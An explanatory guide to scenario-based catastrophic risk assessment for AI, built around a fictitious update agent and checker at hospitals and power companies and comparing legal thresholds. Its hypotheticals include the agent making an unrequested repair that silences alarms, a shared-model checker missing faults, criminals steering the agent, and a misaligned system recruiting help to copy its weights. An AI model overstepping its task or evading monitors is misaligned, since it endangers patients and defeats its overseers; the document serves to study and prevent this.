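# Scenario-based risk assessment for advanced AI: how to identify direct, facilitated and systemic pathways to catastrophe

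## What a scenario-based assessment does, and the three kinds of pathway

Scenario-based risk assessment is a method for working out how a particular AI system, put to a particular use, could contribute to a catastrophe. Assessors write down sequences of events that start from something about the system and end in large-scale harm. They estimate how likely each sequence is and how much damage it would do, and look for points where something could stop it. The method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Fault trees work backward from a harm to its causes, and event trees work forward from a first event.

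AI developers now face comparable demands. The EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments of the most advanced systems but leave the method largely open. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no consensus on best current practice. Engineers can list and bound the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways that nobody specified beforehand. Authors also use several of the field's central terms to mean different things.

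As a fictitious example, suppose a company sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) that installs software updates at 400 hospitals and 60 power companies. This "update agent" is allowed to run commands on its customers' computers. A second AI system, the "checker", must approve each update before it goes out. Both systems run on the same underlying model.

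### Hazards, scenarios and barriers

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use an ocean to show how a hazard differs from a risk. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Their rough formula is risk = hazard / safeguards, so better safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who does not.

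An AI system's hazards can come from its capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software, or from its tendencies, such as a habit of pressing on with a task after meeting a restriction. They can also come from its affordances, which are the things a deployment lets the system do, such as run commands, spend money or reach the internet. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI asks providers to examine all three, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Affordances matter a great deal for the update agent because its access rights let it run a faulty command in 400 hospitals, whereas the same model behind a chat window could only describe that command.

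A scenario connects one hazard to one harm, meaning a loss that people actually suffer. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a scenario in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* as a logically ordered chain of events. They say it should specify the first event, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the places where existing protections may work or fail, and the final harm. Here is a scenario for the update agent. Most of the 400 hospitals use the same make of infusion pump, the device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The manufacturer issues an update with a fault that shows only after a pump has run for three days. The agent tests the update for an hour, finds nothing wrong and submits it. The checker approves it, and the agent installs it everywhere in one night. Three days later, pumps stop in intensive care wards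 across the country, and patients die before nurses can replace them.

Assessors can inspect every link in that chain, which they could not do with a general claim such as "AI could fail dangerously in health care." They can ask how long trial runs last, whether the checker examines anything that the agent has not already examined, why the rollout must reach all the hospitals in one night, and how many spare pumps a ward keeps. Each question concerns a barrier, meaning anything that can stop a scenario between its first event and the harm.

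No list can include every variant of a scenario. The fault might be in patient monitors instead of pumps, or appear after three weeks. Kaplan and Garrick concede that the "scenarios" in an ordinary risk analysis are categories of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. A pathway is a family of scenarios that share the same causal route. The pump scenario belongs to a pathway in which the agent spreads a hidden fault to many sites before anyone notices it. A barrier that works against one scenario in this pathway, such as a slower rollout, will usually work against the others.

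### Risk as a set of triplets

To ask what the risk is, in Kaplan and Garrick's account, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form a triplet for each scenario, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage.

Many people shorten this to "probability times consequence", a formula that Kaplan and Garrick consider misleading. Suppose assessors give the pump scenario a chance of 1 in 100 each year and expect 50 deaths from it, while they give a regional blackout a chance of 1 in 10,000 and expect 5,000 deaths. Multiplying gives half a death a year in both cases. Yet a hospital system could recover from the first and learn from it, while the second might overwhelm every emergency service in the region. Kaplan and Garrick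 preserve this difference by adding up probabilities from the worst scenario downward. If the two scenarios can't both happen, the chance of 5,000 or more deaths is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of 50 or more is 101 in 10,000. Plotting these sums for a long list of scenarios produces a "risk curve", and they define risk as the whole curve rather than its average. If an assessment then sets a loss threshold of 1,000 deaths, above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe, only the blackout qualifies.

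The AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity, which leaves out the other member of the triplet, the scenario. But nobody can say how probable a hospital catastrophe is without some idea of how it would happen, and a new AI product has no long record of accidents from which to estimate how often they happen.

### Why a list of capabilities is not enough

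AI companies put much of their effort into measuring what their models can do. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop there. They object that a capability is only a source of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Their objection is strong because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that write working code can also help write malicious code.

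The update agent needs skill at finding flaws in software to do its job, and that skill can lead to at least three quite different harms.

While installing a routine update, the agent detects a flaw in the software of bedside monitors. It writes a repair that nobody asked for, the checker passes it, and the agent installs it. The repair inadvertently silences an alarm, and patients die unnoticed.

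A criminal group steals an administrator's login from the company that sells the agent. The group directs the agent to look for flaws in a power company's computers, uses the results to cut off the electricity supply, and demands a ransom.

The agent finds a flaw in control software that power companies across the region use, and repairs it correctly. Each repair requires a short restart of some equipment. Agents from several other vendors, which serve other power companies, find the same flaw in the same week. Each vendor keeps its restarts within a limit that is safe for its own customers. On one cold evening, the combined restarts take so much equipment out of service that the grid cannot meet demand. Holding back any one vendor's restarts would not have prevented the shortage.

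A test of flaw-finding would give the agent the same score in all three cases. The score doesn't reflect who is instructing the agent, what else is connected to the equipment, which protections are in place, or how often the agent will use the skill unasked. Removing the skill would block all three scenarios but leave no product. An assessor who wants to keep the agent and reduce the danger needs to trace the chain of events in each scenario to find where someone could intervene.

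### Whose decision turns activity into harm?

Each case involves the same agent with the same skill, but the agent's activity becomes harmful at a different step. An assessor can tell the cases apart by asking whose decision, if anyone's, turns that activity into harm.

In the case of the bedside monitors, the decision was the system's own. This is a direct pathway, in which the system's misaligned or mistaken actions cause harm that nobody intended. "Decision" here means that the agent selected one action when others were open to it, and implies nothing about a mind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this sort of harm requires neither consciousness nor hostility. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, separate hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards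 of competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. The unrequested repair involves both, since the agent overstepped its task and misjudged the effect.

In the stolen login example, the criminals intend the harm. A facilitated pathway is one in which a person intends harm and either uses the system's help or takes control of the system to cause it. The system may work perfectly throughout. Security specialists have long built scenarios of this type, a practice they call threat modelling. As Touzet and colleagues use the term, threat modelling normally assumes an adversary, so an assessment that relied on it alone would leave out the examples of the monitors and the cold evening.

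In a systemic pathway, harm arises through interaction, shared dependence or accumulation across connected systems, and no single act is enough to cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a useful check, describing "structural" harms as those that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The 2010 "flash crash", which *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) cites, is a real precedent. Trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US stocks within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

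Some scenarios combine two pathways. Suppose the criminals cut off one power company, expecting only a ransom from it. The sudden loss overloads neighbouring companies, whose protective equipment disconnects them in turn, and the region goes dark. The criminals' decision explains the first outage, but no one decided that it should spread and become forty. An assessor can split the chain there, treating the first part as facilitated and the second as systemic. Other combinations are possible. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the developer's control. They say that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover everything, and they expect that in mixed cases developers should mainly combine the protections for each part.

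### What the sorting is good for

Critch and Russell argue that a classification is useful if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They note that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but help no one. The direct, facilitated and systemic kinds are useful even if they overlap, because each calls for different barriers and so points to different interventions.

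Longer trial runs, a staged rollout and narrower access rights all limit the harm the agent's own errors can cause, but they don't keep a thief out of an administrator's account. The company needs secure logins, checks on who is giving instructions, and monitoring for suspicious requests to guard against that. Neither set of measures would have helped much on the cold evening, when the grid needed spare capacity and the vendors needed a way to coordinate their restarts. The company that sells the update agent has very little control over either.

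The checker shows how one barrier can fail for unrelated reasons. In the monitor scenario, it may overlook the silenced alarm because it runs on the same model as the agent and shares its blind spot. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components or barriers fail together because they share a weakness. In the criminals' scenario, the checker may approve the work even if it shares no weakness with the agent, because the request comes from a valid account and resembles maintenance. In the grid scenario, it examines one repair at a time, and each repair is sound on its own. Replacing it with a checker built by another company would help in the monitor scenario, might help a little in the criminals' scenario, and would not help in the grid scenario.

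Some barriers even work against each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, or making it behave as people intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, training the update agent to follow its operator's instructions more faithfully makes unrequested repairs rarer, but it also gives anyone who steals the operator's login a more dependable tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until such methods are in use, an assessor who enters "better alignment" as a barrier against every scenario on the list will probably get the facilitated ones wrong.

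### Other ways of dividing the same ground

Other authors make similar distinctions under different names. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of risk: AI-driven risk, where a system's autonomous actions are a main cause of the harm; AI-enabled risk, where the system adds to the powers of a harmful user; and sociotechnical risk, which arises among people, institutions and machines. Shah and colleagues divide risk into four areas, and Bengio and colleagues into three. An influential earlier paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), lists four sources of risk, two of which concern the pressures on developers and how they run their organisations. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

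| Classification | Direct | Facilitated | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sienicki and Sienicki | AI-driven | AI-enabled | Sociotechnical |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment, mistakes | Misuse | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Systemic risks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs, part of organizational risks | Malicious use | AI race |

The matches are loose, and some of the differences affect what an assessor would list. Shah and colleagues divide the direct kind according to whether the system "knows" that it is causing a harm its developer did not intend. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. They then set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely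 and should do the same for AI. That may be right in general, but one of the precautions they name is to avoid deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. The update agent, with its command rights at 60 power companies, is such a deployment, so its assessors cannot set mistakes aside for the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Their chapter on these risks covers slow, society-wide changes to the labour market and human autonomy, so a blackout caused by coinciding restarts would not obviously fit there.

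Competitive pressure and poor management complicate classification in another way. If the update agent's maker shortens its trial runs to beat a rival to market, Hendrycks and colleagues would point to the race, and Sienicki and Sienicki would point to the sociotechnical setting. The pump scenario remains direct under the test of whose decision turns activity into harm. The haste explains why one of its barriers was weak. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition often works through other mechanisms, such as evaluation and deployment timing, and is less often a separate first event. Competition therefore belongs in many scenarios as a condition that makes failure more likely.

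Critch and Russell come closest to the sorting test, since they classify large-scale harms by whose actions led to them, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. However, their questions concern the people who created the technology. If the company in the stolen login case foresaw a large effect on society but no serious danger, their decision tree classes the case as "worse than expected", along with a popular product that creates problems and then partly relieves them, only for its own users. That classification is fair to the company but gives little help to someone deciding whether to spend money on testing or on login security. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects and compares published classifications, also records which entity acted and whether it did so on purpose, and adds the stage of the system's life at which the risk arises.

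The literature uses "direct" in several senses. Some papers use it to mean only first-order or fast. Wisakanto and colleagues call a pathway direct if harm spreads along it rapidly, and their example is the exploitation of a security flaw that compromises a system at once. By the sorting test, however, that pathway is facilitated if an attacker exploits the flaw. A direct pathway can also be slow by the same test. An agent that corrupts dosage records a little each week for a year still harms patients by its own actions. Sienicki and Sienicki use "direct" for harm that travels through tools and connected systems, as opposed to harm that travels through people who act on what an AI has told them.

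The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explain that the core of the legal definition of "systemic risk" in EU law is a risk specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. This has little to do with connected systems, so one person's use of such a model to build a chemical weapon can be a systemic risk under EU law and a facilitated pathway in a scenario-based assessment.

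## Setting the scope: which system, which losses, and what counts as contributing

Before assessors write any scenarios, they have to decide which system they are examining and how large a loss must be to count. They must also decide how closely the system has to be tied to the loss, what period to cover, and what alternative to compare against. Depending on these decisions, an assessment of the update agent could produce many catastrophic scenarios or none.

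### A model, a deployment or a whole company

The narrowest unit is the model on its own. California's SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) starts from this unit and covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can test a model before anyone buys it, and the results are useful for every product that runs on it.

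For the update agent, however, a list of scenarios at the level of the model would be incomplete. Assessors could include someone using the model to find software flaws or get help with a weapon, or thieves stealing its weights, but not the pump scenario, because the model on its own isn't connected to any pump. They would also miss the weakness in the checker, which comes from the company using the same model as both agent and checker. At the level of the model, those two uses are a single item.

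Using the deployment as the unit of assessment, meaning the model together with its affordances, its barriers and the customers it serves, makes both problems visible. It also takes a lot of work, since a popular model may have thousands of deployments. Legal duties also don't match this unit well. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, points out that New York's law does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use other firms' models or build applications on them. If the update agent's seller licenses its model from another company, the seller has no duties under that law, even though it knows about the 400 hospitals. The duties fall on the model's developer, which may not know about the pumps.

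A wider unit of assessment includes everything a company does with AI internally. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Suppose the seller's engineers let one copy of the model write changes to the checker and another copy review them. An error could weaken the checker months before a faulty update arrives. Assessors who assumed the checker worked would start their scenario too late to find that error. SB 53 requires large developers to assess internal use as well as deployment, a term the act uses only for making a model available to a third party.

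None of these units covers the whole of the cold evening, when several vendors' restarts together overloaded the grid. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raises the same problem with the first version (2023) of Anthropic's safety framework. A definition applied to one model at a time can miss a family of models that each stay below the catastrophic level but exceed it together. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, but not relying on them alone. More simply, assessors of a single deployment can include scenarios that run through systems outside the unit, provided the unit plays a part in them. The cold evening then goes on every vendor's list, which duplicates some work but means no vendor can assume that another has dealt with it.

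### How large a loss

The death tolls now used as loss thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, amended in March 2026, will use the same figures as California from January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Harvard's Belfer Center has published a "pre-mortem" of an AI-enabled terrorist attack, in which researchers imagine that the attack has happened and work out how it came about. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, describes its threshold in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The highest figures come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which researchers asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become.

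| Threshold | Harm to people | Financial harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident involving one of three listed kinds of conduct by the model |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | The same as California |
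| Belfer Center pre-mortem | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damages | A terrorism incident |
| MIT expert study | Over 1 million killed | Over $100 billion in damage | The figures are examples; intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation also counts |

Suppose the failed infusion pumps kill 50 patients and seriously injure another 30. California's casualty threshold is "more than 50" people killed or seriously injured, so the scenario meets it with 80, though the deaths alone would not. The scenario fails the Belfer test because nobody intended the harm, and its losses are far below the MIT figures. A regional blackout that killed 5,000 people and cost $20 billion would also meet California's thresholds but not MIT's.

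The thresholds also weigh money against lives differently. One casualty corresponds to $20 million of property damage in SB 53, while one death corresponds to $100,000 in the MIT study. Under the MIT figures, taken literally, a financial collapse costing $150 billion would be a catastrophe, but 500,000 deaths alone would not.

Three of the four rows give the same thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right. Casper says the pre-mortem's thresholds come from frontier AI laws. Those laws resemble one another because New York rewrote its act to match California's, and Illinois then used the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An earlier version of California's bill set the line at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

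Kasirzadeh objects that companies' thresholds lack a rigorous justification, and warns that a developer seeking lighter oversight could argue for a higher one. No calculation will produce a correct threshold, but the choice does less damage if assessors set it low and record the size of every loss above it. Anyone who cares only about the largest disasters can then look at the far end of the risk curve. A high threshold would exclude the pump scenario before anyone had examined it. Smaller disasters also have more precedents, which makes their chains of events easier to check. The main drawback of a low threshold is that assessors have more scenarios to list. Fifty serious injuries is the scale of a bad train crash, and assessors in a dangerous industry might find dozens of ways to reach it.

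### What counts as contributing

Anthropic's 2023 framework, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, counted devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The pump scenario could satisfy both conditions if the loss were large enough. The stolen login scenario is doubtful because the criminals caused the outage, using the agent as a tool. The cold evening scenario fails because the shortage did not depend on any one vendor's agent. If assessors apply the test to each vendor in turn, they will clear every vendor and attribute the blackout to none of their systems. Kasirzadeh gives larger-scale examples of what the definition overlooks, such as an international AI arms race that makes conflict more likely.

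SB 53 uses a looser standard. The developer's activities, including storing, using and deploying the model, must "materially contribute" to the loss. The act does not define "materially". On an ordinary reading, the phrase covers all three kinds of pathway, because a cause can contribute without being sufficient or even necessary. If a model works with other software, the resulting harm counts only if the model's own contribution was material. An assessor could therefore leave out a blackout in which the update agent played only a trivial part.

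New York's original act, still available on the legal database Counsel Stack, covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. The word "enabled" suits facilitated pathways because it describes giving someone else the means to act. But the act counted harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable changes to design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

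In the stolen login case, the agent's access to the power company was clearly a substantial factor. It is arguable whether theft was a *probable* consequence of selling the agent or only a possible one. Under the last condition, the harm counts only if a reasonable precaution, such as a second check at login, would have stopped the criminals. That is a sensible way to decide whether a developer deserves blame, but it would serve a risk assessor badly, because before deciding whether to sell the product, the company most needs to know about the scenarios that no reasonable precaution can stop. The clause had no effect on purely direct pathways, in which no person inflicts the harm. It also fitted the cold evening case poorly, because many vendors acted and none meant to hurt anyone.

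New York has since repealed that text, according to the amending bill in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The current definition uses California's "materially contribute" without an intervening-actor clause. Courts may still ask similar questions in other cases. The act leaves existing rights and remedies in place, according to the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), so a hospital could still sue over a failed pump.

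Experts in the MIT study rated each type of actor's "causal influence", the extent to which the actor causes or contributes to a harm. A graded measure is useful for systemic pathways, where a vendor responsible for a third of the restarts is more accountable than one responsible for a fiftieth.

### Which harms the statutes name

Although "materially contribute" is broad, the state laws narrow it by listing what the model must have done. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists three things: giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of its developer or user. The weapons entry describes a facilitated pathway. The other two describe direct pathways, though the entry on crimes and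 cyberattacks could also cover a case where a person starts an attack and leaves the system to carry it out.

The pump scenario therefore exceeds California's casualty threshold but falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Installing an approved update in good faith is not a cyberattack and would not ordinarily be any of the listed crimes, and the agent did not evade anyone's control. The unrequested repair to the bedside monitors comes closer to evasion, but it is hard to call it that because the agent submitted the repair to the checker in the normal way.

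The stolen login is harder to classify. The agent's conduct is a cyberattack, but criminals were directing it, and the entry applies only where there is no meaningful human oversight. A regulator could argue that oversight must mean oversight by the developer or a legitimate operator, but the act doesn't specify whose. If a thief's supervision counts, the definition covers an attack that the agent carries out alone but excludes the same attack when criminals steer it closely.

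New York's original wording was wider in this respect because it covered conduct that would amount to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The pump scenario could have qualified if a human technician would have been criminally reckless to install an update in 400 hospitals after an hour's trial, although it would have needed 100 casualties instead of 80. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate would have applied to models acting with "limited" human intervention, whereas the version that became law required "no meaningful" intervention. The draft would have made it harder for a company to escape the definition by having an employee glance at each update.

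No entry on the current list describes a systemic pathway. On the cold evening, for example, every restart was lawful. SB 53 also requires the loss to arise from a "single incident", which it does not define. This requirement would probably exclude gradual harms, such as the slow loss of trust in democratic institutions that Kasirzadeh describes and the concentration of power that the MIT experts assessed. The law firm Goodwin observes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the act concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy.

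The legislature's findings suggest why, since they refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which correspond roughly to facilitated and direct pathways. A statute that carries penalties can reasonably use a narrow list, because developers need to know what they must report and can't trace every distant effect of their products on society. A company examining its own product needs that protection less, and if it copies the statutory list into its scope, it will leave out its most ordinary accidents.

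### How long, and compared with what

A probability means little without a time period. If the pump scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and nothing changes, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 in 100. The MIT study covered the five years from 2025 to 2030. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no time period and refer only to "foreseeable" risk.

Five years allows time for slow pathways, such as a growing dependence on the agent that leaves hospitals without staff who can install updates by hand. But the company may replace the underlying model within months, add customers and change the access rights, so a five-year list would soon be out of date. One year suits a deployment better, as long as the company repeats the assessment. Assessors should also decide whether the harm itself has to occur within the year, or only the first event leading to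 it. If the agent installs a hidden fault in November and the equipment fails in February, counting only harms that occur by December would miss it. Including every scenario whose first event falls within the year avoids this.

The comparison case is what would happen without the system. Without the update agent, technicians might install the same faulty pump update hospital by hospital over several weeks. The first pumps would stop while most hospitals still had the old version, and the technicians could halt the remaining installations. The agent therefore spreads the manufacturer's fault faster and to more hospitals.

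The comparison can also favour the agent. Suppose hospitals that update by hand leave known flaws open for months, and their chance of an attack that kills more than 50 patients is 3 in 100 each year. The agent cuts that chance to 1 in 100 but adds the pump scenario, which has a yearly chance of 1 in 100. A hospital deciding whether to buy the agent needs the total, which falls from about 3 in 100 to about 2 in 100. The company building the agent needs the pump figure separately, because a net figure would hide a danger the company could remove.

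SB 53 sets its own limited comparison case by excluding risk from information that a model provides if the public can find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that openly downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only about six months. If developers could compare their models with those, each could soon report that its model added almost no risk, even as dangerous information became easier to obtain. The exclusion applies only to information, so it provides no comparison case for an agent that runs commands on a power company's computers.

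For systemic pathways, removing one product may be the wrong comparison. If the company withdrew the update agent, a competitor might take over its contracts and schedule the same restarts, leaving the losses almost unchanged. Assessors can instead ask what would have happened if none of the vendors' agents had been operating, or if the vendors had coordinated their restarts. The two cases in the MIT study, "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations", are somewhat like the coordination comparison. Both include AI, so comparing them shows what extra precautions would achieve, not how much risk AI adds.

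### The scope statement for the update agent

The company adopts the figures from SB 53, whether or not the law applies to it, but drops the list of conduct so that accidents and systemic failures stay in the assessment. Its scope statement reads:

> The assessment covers the deployment, which comprises the agent, the checker, their access rights, the people and tools that can change either of them, and the 400 hospitals and 60 power companies they serve. A scenario may pass through other companies' systems if the agent plays a part in it. A loss counts if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Losses from one shared cause count as one incident, even if they occur at different sites or times. The agent contributes materially if removing its actions, or those of all similar agents together, would have prevented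 the loss or greatly reduced it, whether or not a person intended the harm. The assessment includes scenarios whose first event falls within the next year, even if the harm comes later. Assessors compare each scenario with the case in which staff at the hospitals and power companies install the same updates by hand. For systemic scenarios, they also consider the case in which no vendor's agent is operating. They record the comparison beside each scenario and do not subtract it.

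## Generating scenarios: forward from the system and backward from the harm

Once a scope statement has settled what belongs on the list, assessors can find scenarios by working forward from features of the system to the harms they might lead to, or backward from a harm to its possible causes. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both. Forward work can reveal harms that nobody had in mind, while backward work keeps the analysis tied to losses that people would actually suffer. Backward work can also begin earlier, because forward work needs a fairly definite system to start from. A hospital's managers, for example, know which losses would be unacceptable long before they know which agent they will buy.

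### Forward from the system's features

Wisakanto and colleagues sort the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories. These are capabilities, affordances, domain knowledge (what the system knows about particular fields, such as medical devices) and impact domains (what is harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere). Each category branches into narrower "aspects" and then into single hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, so assessors have to add those that fit their own system.

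Assessors then treat one aspect at a time as the bottleneck. They suppose that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. For example, hospitals might eventually let the update agent manage their backups as well as their updates. If it deleted old software versions to free up storage, no hospital could go back to the previous version after a bad update. Or the agent might stay the same while the hospitals become more vulnerable. After years of relying on it, they might have dismissed the technicians who could install software by hand. If the agent were then out of service for a month, known flaws would go unpatched at every hospital. Neither scenario requires a more capable model, so an assessor who considered only growing capabilities would probably miss both.

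For each aspect, assessors also look for harm from both competence and incompetence. An agent that is very good at keeping software up to date might restart a scanner during an operation, while one that is bad at telling devices apart might install the wrong version on a ventilator. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and consider these harms harder to assess, because standard tests mostly measure how often a system fails at its task. They also warn that an AI system can be both competent and incompetent, such as when it is excellent at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects.

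The next step is to check pairs of aspects, because two aspects together may create a new route to harm, enlarge a known one or change its character. The update agent has access to hospitals and to power companies, and each kind of access seems manageable alone. But in one night the agent could take several hospitals' backup generators offline to update their controllers and also restart equipment at the power company that supplies those hospitals. If the restart goes wrong, the hospitals lose mains power while their generators are off. Neither customer would foresee the conflict, because neither knows the other's maintenance schedule.

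This check quickly becomes laborious, since twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest going through the pairs but covering larger groups by collecting known and imagined threats.

To turn a possible harm into a pathway, assessors fill in six elements. The table does this for the generators.

| Element | Generator example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Permission to restart equipment at both hospitals and power companies |
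| Hazard close to the source | The agent plans each customer's maintenance separately |
| Intermediate steps | Generators go out of service; grid equipment restarts and fails |
| Propagation operator, meaning how the danger spreads or grows between steps | Correlation: many hospitals in the region have chosen the same quiet night |
| Hazard close to the harm | Hospitals have neither mains power nor generators |
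| Terminal aspect | Patients' lives and health |

Assessors can easily leave out the propagation operator, but without it this example would involve only one hospital. They can also swap operators to make variants. Wisakanto and colleagues list "entrainment", in which people adapt their practices to the system. In a variant that uses it, hospital staff stop testing the generators themselves because the agent does it, and nobody notices when one no longer starts.

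### Backward from the harm: a fault tree

To draw a fault tree, engineers write down a loss, called the top event, and work out its immediate causes. They do the same for each cause until they reach events they do not need to break down further. Logic gates connect the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them.

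Here is a small tree for the pump scenario, with numbers for the events at the bottom.

- Top event: more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury when infusion pumps stop at many hospitals. This requires all of the following (AND):
  - The update contains a hidden fault, because (OR)
    - the manufacturer introduced it (1), or
    - the agent introduced it while adapting the update to hospitals' settings (2).
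  - The agent's trial does not expose the fault, because (OR)
    - the trial ends before the fault appears (3), or
    - the underlying model mistakes a stopped pump for one on standby (4).
  - The checker approves the update, because (OR)
    - it runs no longer trial of its own (5), or
    - it makes the same mistake about standby (4).
  - The agent installs the update at every hospital in one night (6).
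  - Wards have too few spare pumps (7).

A minimal cut set is a combination of bottom events that is sufficient to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has four: {1, 4, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 5, 6, 7} and {2, 3, 5, 6, 7}. The first two sets are shorter because event 4 defeats both the trial and the checker, a common-cause failure that results from building both on one model.

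Events 6 and 7 appear in all four sets, so either a staged rollout or a good stock of spare pumps would block every route in the tree. A longer trial, the obvious repair after such an accident, would remove event 3 and break the last two sets, but the first two would remain. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which vulnerabilities to analyse and repair first.

When a full tree would take too long, assessors can use a fishbone diagram. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) explains that they put the unwanted event at the fish's head and draw categories of causes as its bones, commonly machinery, people, environment, methods, management and money. Within each category, they keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. The categories help assessors consider causes beyond the technology. Under "money", for example, someone might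 point out that hospitals pay for the agent by the number of machines it keeps up to date, which rewards fast rollouts.

### Following one branch forward: an event tree

Fault trees show which combinations of events are enough to cause the harm, but not the order in which they happen. To work out the order, assessors can pick one bottom event, such as the manufacturer issuing a faulty update (event 1), and follow it forward through each barrier.

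The agent's trial may expose the fault, in which case the agent rejects the update and nobody is hurt. If the trial misses the fault, the checker may still reject the update. If the checker approves it, the agent may install it in stages, waiting a week after the first ten hospitals. Pumps at those ten then stop on the third day, and the company halts the rollout. A few patients may die, but the loss stays below the threshold in the scope statement. If the agent instead installs the update everywhere at once, the catastrophe follows only if wards don't have enough spare pumps to avoid most of the deaths.

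This tree has only five endings because the sequence stops as soon as one of the four barriers works. Otherwise, there could be 16 combinations of barriers working and failing. The near misses among the five endings are useful because a company can watch for them. If the checker often rejects updates that passed the agent's trial, the company can learn that the trial is weak before any patient is hurt.

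Engineers often combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain why each barrier might fail, and they can add probabilities later. A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, with its causes and the barriers against them on the left and its consequences on the right. If the critical event is "the agent has installed a faulty update at many hospitals", the trial and the checker are on the left. The only safeguard on the right is the spare pumps, so the company has put nearly all its effort into prevention and little into recovery.

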